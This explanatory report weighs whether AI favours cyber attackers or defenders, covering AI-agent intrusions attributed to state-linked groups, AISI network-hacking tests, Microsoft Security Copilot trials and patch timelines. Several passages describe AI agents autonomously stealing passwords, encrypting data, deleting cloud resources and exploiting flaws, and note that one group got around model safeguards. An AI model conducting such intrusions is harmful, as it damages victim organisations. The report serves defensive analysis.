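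The agent did not do everything "from beginning to end" by itself. Someone had to choose to launch the operation. The agent's most valuable password, the one for the database's administrator account, came from a separate, earlier break-in, according to Callahan on the news site Forkast. The agent still did the reconnaissance, stole further passwords, encrypted data and demanded a ransom.

Microsoft then found related activity among its own customers. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, linked JADEPUFFER to attacks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that used stolen accounts of the kind programs use to sign in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* that in one 18-hour intrusion, the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted. The "Storm" name indicates that the group's identity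 was still uncertain, so the case is evidence about autonomous attacks but not about what governments do.

Microsoft said that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity "remain low" and that people still gave meaningful direction to any complex intrusion in most of the real operations it observed. The initial break-ins in the JADEPUFFER-like cases consistently exploited exposed services with known flaws. Microsoft's own team of test attackers concluded that AI had sharply reduced the effort of finding and using existing ways in but had not created a new class of attack.

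That conclusion is close to OpenAI's finding of no novel capability. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, went further than Microsoft and reported the edition as a warning that attackers had gained the advantage. Microsoft, however, also wrote that the same abilities could strengthen defense.

Microsoft's account changed again within three weeks. On 21 October, Microsoft reported in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) that a group called Storm-0940 had used an AI agent toolkit, ARTEX, in an attack involving ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. The group then misused the sign-in credentials of applications in many organizations' Microsoft 365 systems. In 2024, Microsoft had described Storm-0940 as Chinese.

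In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described more attacks with the same toolkit, ARTEX. Hackers used it to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application credentials that developers had left exposed. Agents then used the credentials to act inside the victims' organizations.

Microsoft said in March that it had not seen threat actors use agents on a large scale, so the October campaign, which involved a state-affiliated group, marks a change. Microsoft described ARTEX as accelerating the compromise, but people may still have chosen the targets and directed the main steps.

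### What laboratory tests can settle

By December 2026, models were succeeding at much harder tests than those of the spring. The AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it. In April, the institute had reported the first success on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own.

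Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) found that the model could exploit flaws and move through a network on its own, and cheaply. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. These results overturn the 2024 conclusion about what models can do, which rested partly on the expert tests of GPT-4.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test did not include the refusals that a hacker with an ordinary account would meet. No security staff were watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments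 in response to the result, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Safeguards are also a weaker barrier for some groups than for others. Coral Sleet has already got around them at least once. Other groups can turn to open-weight models, which were about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks, by the estimate in Microsoft's guide. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, but that a cheap "harness" (a program that manages a model's work on a task) then closed the gap.

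None of these tests can show what state groups are doing, because they measure whether an attack is possible with a model, target and goal that the testers chose. Even if an attack is possible, a military intelligence agency may not use an AI agent for it. The agency may already have skilled staff, and it may not trust an agent that could make mistakes or attract attention in an operation that has to stay secret for years. Evidence about its behavior has to come from user accounts that AI companies catch or from investigations of actual break-ins.

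Those investigations can miss AI use too. To the victim, an intrusion run by an agent may look like the work of a fast, well-organized person, and Microsoft can count it as AI-orchestrated only if the agent leaves recognizable traces. The low volumes Microsoft reports are therefore better read as a minimum than as a measure of how many hackers use agents.

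## Is there good evidence that AI favors defenders?

There is good evidence that AI helps security teams with some of their work. In Microsoft's trials of its own assistant, Security Copilot, analysts worked about a quarter faster with it and were usually more accurate. Whether AI favors defenders overall also depends on how much it helps attackers, which Microsoft didn't measure in these trials. Microsoft's figures on how fast attackers exploit software flaws suggest attackers have the advantage for now, though defenders may gain more in the long run.

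### Microsoft's argument

Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023. During the preview that followed, it wrote that generative AI could "help us regain an advantage against cybercriminals". Its *Governments and Policymakers Executive Summary* (2025) called AI "both a defensive necessity and a target". By October 2026, Microsoft was claiming only that the capabilities that help attackers "can strengthen defense" too. This is much weaker than the preview's claim, because a technology can strengthen defense while strengthening attack even more.

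Microsoft has several reasons for thinking that defenders could still gain the advantage, including its larger supply of data. A hacking group sees only its own operations, while Microsoft receives signals from millions of organizations and can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes this ability to observe, act and share intelligence at scale as "the differentiation that matters".

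Microsoft also expects AI to sort through alerts faster than people can and to relieve understaffed teams. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* that Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, said the firms that run security for Microsoft's customers can't hire professionals fast enough. Finally, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

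### What Security Copilot does with an alert

Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's mailbox, sends fraudulent emails from it and deletes the sent copies. Microsoft's detection software raises alerts about the suspicious steps and groups the alerts into one "incident" for an analyst to investigate. The analyst can then use Security Copilot. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) describes its main functions.

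1. It gathers the evidence, which the analyst would otherwise check piece by piece, and writes a readable summary.
2. If the intruder ran a script, it explains what the script does.
3. The analyst can ask a question in ordinary language, such as which other accounts the intruder used, and Copilot turns it into a search of the security logs. It can also look up intelligence about known threats.
4. It suggests a response, such as disconnecting a computer or restricting an account. The analyst decides what to do and closes the incident.

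Microsoft has since added agents that do more of the work themselves. The Phishing Triage Agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and closes those it judges harmless, so analysts see only the ones it considers malicious.

### Microsoft's studies

Microsoft ran all the main studies of Security Copilot. Several were randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to use a tool or do without it, so they can credit differences in the results to the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested it on novices in October 2023 and on experienced analysts in the following months. Bono, Grana and Xu studied security teams at work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) covers staff who manage devices and accounts, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for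 Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the newer agent.

| Participants | Randomized? | Speed with Copilot | Accuracy with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 security novices | Yes | 26% faster | 35% more accurate |
| 147 experienced analysts | Yes | 22–23% faster | 7% more accurate |
| 89 organizations with Copilot, 88 without | No | 30% lower mean time to resolution from the third month | Not measured |
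| IT administrators | Yes | 30% faster | 35% more accurate |
| 167 analysts sorting reported emails | Yes | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | Up to 77% higher combined score |

Microsoft first announced that novices using Security Copilot were 44% more accurate, a figure repeated in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Edelman and colleagues later revised their rules for excluding unreliable data, and the gain fell to 35%. That is still large, but they warned that the tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do.

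The speed figures in that trial are estimates of how long people without Copilot would have needed to reach the same accuracy, not differences in actual finishing times. Novices without Copilot finished only about five minutes later than those with it, partly because many gave up or guessed. Novices who used Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, so customers' impressions of time saved are poor evidence.

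The trial does support the argument about short-staffed teams. On a 15-point test, novices with Copilot averaged 9.67, while experienced analysts without it averaged 9.07. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate rounds and the experienced analysts had to work without their usual tools.

Experienced analysts gained less, and not on every task. With Copilot they were 26% slower at choosing how to respond to the attack. Edelman and colleagues thought this was probably because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. The analysts' written summaries contained 49% more of the key facts, but the LLM that graded them had no instructions to look for unsupported claims, so they could also have contained more errors.

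#### Evidence from live security teams

Bono and colleagues studied 95,522 real incidents from March to August 2024. They matched organizations that had adopted Copilot with similar ones that had not, and compared how the average time to close an incident (mean time to resolution) changed in each group after adoption. There was no clear difference in the first two months, but from the third month the adopters' time was 30% lower relative to the other group.

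This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no improvement to a cut of about half. Because the organizations chose whether to buy Copilot, something else could also explain the gain. Bono and colleagues give the example of a security team that uses a larger budget both to buy Copilot and to hire more analysts.

The main analysis also includes only incidents that teams closed within 12 hours. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar result. Both analyses leave out incidents that nobody resolves, which may be as many as 67% of the total, according to an estimate that Bono and colleagues cite. Resolving other incidents faster might free analysts to deal with these, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

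#### The phishing trial

In the trial of the Phishing Triage Agent, each analyst sorted 25 emails taken from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The headline results assume that analysts review only the emails the agent flags and that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on those 93 emails. An analyst then can't raise a false alarm, because every email they see is malicious. About 83% of the productivity gain came from not reviewing the harmless emails.

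Bono also calculated results for a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails. Under these conditions, analysts using the agent found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without it. With the less accurate agent, they caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without an agent. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of protection.

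Bono changed some of the agent's verdicts to see how analysts react to mistakes. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. Bono took this as a reason not to have people recheck emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it. An attacker who learns to write emails that fool the agent may therefore fool the analyst too. The trial didn't test this, because it used ordinary reported emails rather than ones written to fool the agent.

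#### Independent evaluation

Microsoft (2026) wrote in March that "independent randomized controlled studies" supported its claims for the agent, including 77% more accurate verdicts. That number matches the result of the trial by Bono, who works for Microsoft. No independent randomized trial of Security Copilot seems to have been published. The closest thing to an outside evaluation is a study by the research firm Forrester, which appears on a Microsoft-branded page. Some of the benefits Microsoft advertises are projections for a fictional retail company.

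Microsoft has an interest in the results, as McGraw pointed out when the company first reported on the five hacking groups. But its researchers published unflattering findings, such as the slower responses and the missed emails, which makes their favorable results more believable. The trials are decent evidence that Copilot speeds up particular tasks.

### Why faster work may not stop an attack

None of the studies measured how many breaches Copilot prevented, or compared defenders' gains from AI with attackers' gains. The comparison matters because defenders who get faster can still be too slow if attackers speed up more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security team needs 30 hours to find and stop an intruder, who needs 24 hours to steal or encrypt the company's data. If AI cuts the team's time by 30%, to 21 hours, the team stops the intruder in time. But if AI also halves the intruder's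 time, to 12 hours, the team is nine hours too late. It would have to cut its original time by 60% to match the intruder's.

The benefit also depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. Bono and colleagues measured time from when an analyst first opened an incident. If 20 of the team's 30 hours pass before anyone opens it, cutting the remaining ten hours by 30% saves only three. The team then needs 27 hours, which is too slow to stop even the intruder who takes 24.

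Halving the intruder's time is not an extreme assumption. According to Coker, Microsoft reported in 2026 that AI had shortened the work of finding passwords, moving through a network and stealing data from days to minutes. Defenders can also act at that speed if they let software respond without waiting for an analyst. The 2025 edition of Microsoft's report describes a ransomware attack that was stopped in under two minutes. This single example, chosen by Microsoft, shows that defenses can act faster than an analyst, but not how often they succeed.

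### The race to patch flaws

Attackers and defenders also race before any break-in. When someone discovers a software flaw, attackers try to turn it into a working attack, or weaponize it, while defenders try to install a fix. In its guide to the 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft put the median time from discovery in the wild to weaponization at under 24 hours. It also reported that Storm-1175, a ransomware group, had deployed ransomware in as little as 24 hours after exploiting a flaw in a web-facing system.

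These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and 24 hours is Storm-1175's fastest time, not its usual one. Attackers also use only a small fraction of known flaws. Microsoft counted nearly 40,000 newly published flaws in the first half of 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A company can avoid much of the danger by fixing those first, but it has to be quick, because most of them joined the list within a week of becoming public.

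Sometimes even immediate patching is too late. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift (2026), the security firm Mandiant found that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days. This means that attackers, on average, began using a flaw a week before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could pull this average down sharply, so it may not describe the typical flaw. But it suggests that the problem isn't limited to Microsoft's data.

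Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it eventually declines. This is consistent with AI favoring attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. AI speeds up finding flaws, which is most of an attacker's work, but defenders must still write a fix, test it, and install it on every affected machine without disrupting the business. The fix also helps attackers at first. Microsoft's team of test attackers says "a patch is also a disclosure", because it points to the flaw it closes, and AI makes it easier to work out what that flaw was.

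In the long run, though, an attacker can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed. Developers can use AI to search their own code for flaws before they release it, and they have source code that outsiders often lack. If they remove most of the flaws that AI can find, attackers with similar tools will find fewer. This argument holds only if developers remove flaws faster than new software introduces them, and if defenders' models are at least as good as attackers'. Old equipment that no longer receives updates would stay vulnerable in any case.

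### Finding flaws first

OpenAI is trying to bring about defenders' long-run advantage sooner by giving them its most capable models first. In October 2025 it introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. It then set up Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security professionals wider access to its models' hacking abilities. By August 2026 it had a program called Daybreak with two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model for approved defenders, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

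In November, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within limits set by researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. This is better evidence that AI helps defenders than a faster time on a test, because it led to fixes in software that people use.

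The same model built working exploits for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, while GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166. Defenders can use such exploits to see which flaws are urgent, but the exploits would be just as useful to an attacker. OpenAI therefore limited the model to a small number of approved customers at first, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

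Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but probably only about seven months, which is Microsoft's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind. That may be enough for Firefox, which most people's computers update automatically. It is less likely to be enough for a water company that can't easily shut down its equipment to install a patch.

Microsoft's own program, Project Perception, is meant to cover the whole process. Its "red" agents look for weaknesses as an attacker would, its "blue" agents detect and respond to attacks, and its "green" agents make repairs. Microsoft announced the program in July 2026 with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first specialized cybersecurity model, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense*.

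Microsoft made four blue agents and one reconnaissance agent generally available on 18 November, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). A feature for shielding vulnerabilities was still in preview. By early December, customers had been able to use the released agents for less than three weeks, which is too short to tell whether they prevent breaches.

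### Basic protections

Despite its own worrying figures, Microsoft says ordinary security measures still stop most attacks. In its 2025 report, it said multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, blocked more than 99% of unauthorized access attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* (2025). In the 2026 edition, Microsoft still ranks phishing-resistant sign-in and strict control of powerful accounts among the best safeguards. Microsoft's test attackers wrote that most of the account weaknesses they exploit have "nothing to do with AI" and come from giving people too much access.

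Basic measures also work against attackers who use AI. Patching, for instance, would have closed the known flaws used in the JADEPUFFER-like attacks. But the 99% figure covers only attempts to sign in, and a second proof of identity does not protect a server with an unpatched flaw. Coker reported that attacks on public-facing applications rose from 15% of incidents in 2025 to 24% in 2026.

The success of basic protections is also not evidence that AI favors defenders, since multi-factor sign-in works just as well without AI. It does mean many organizations could still become much safer at little cost, whichever side gains more from AI.
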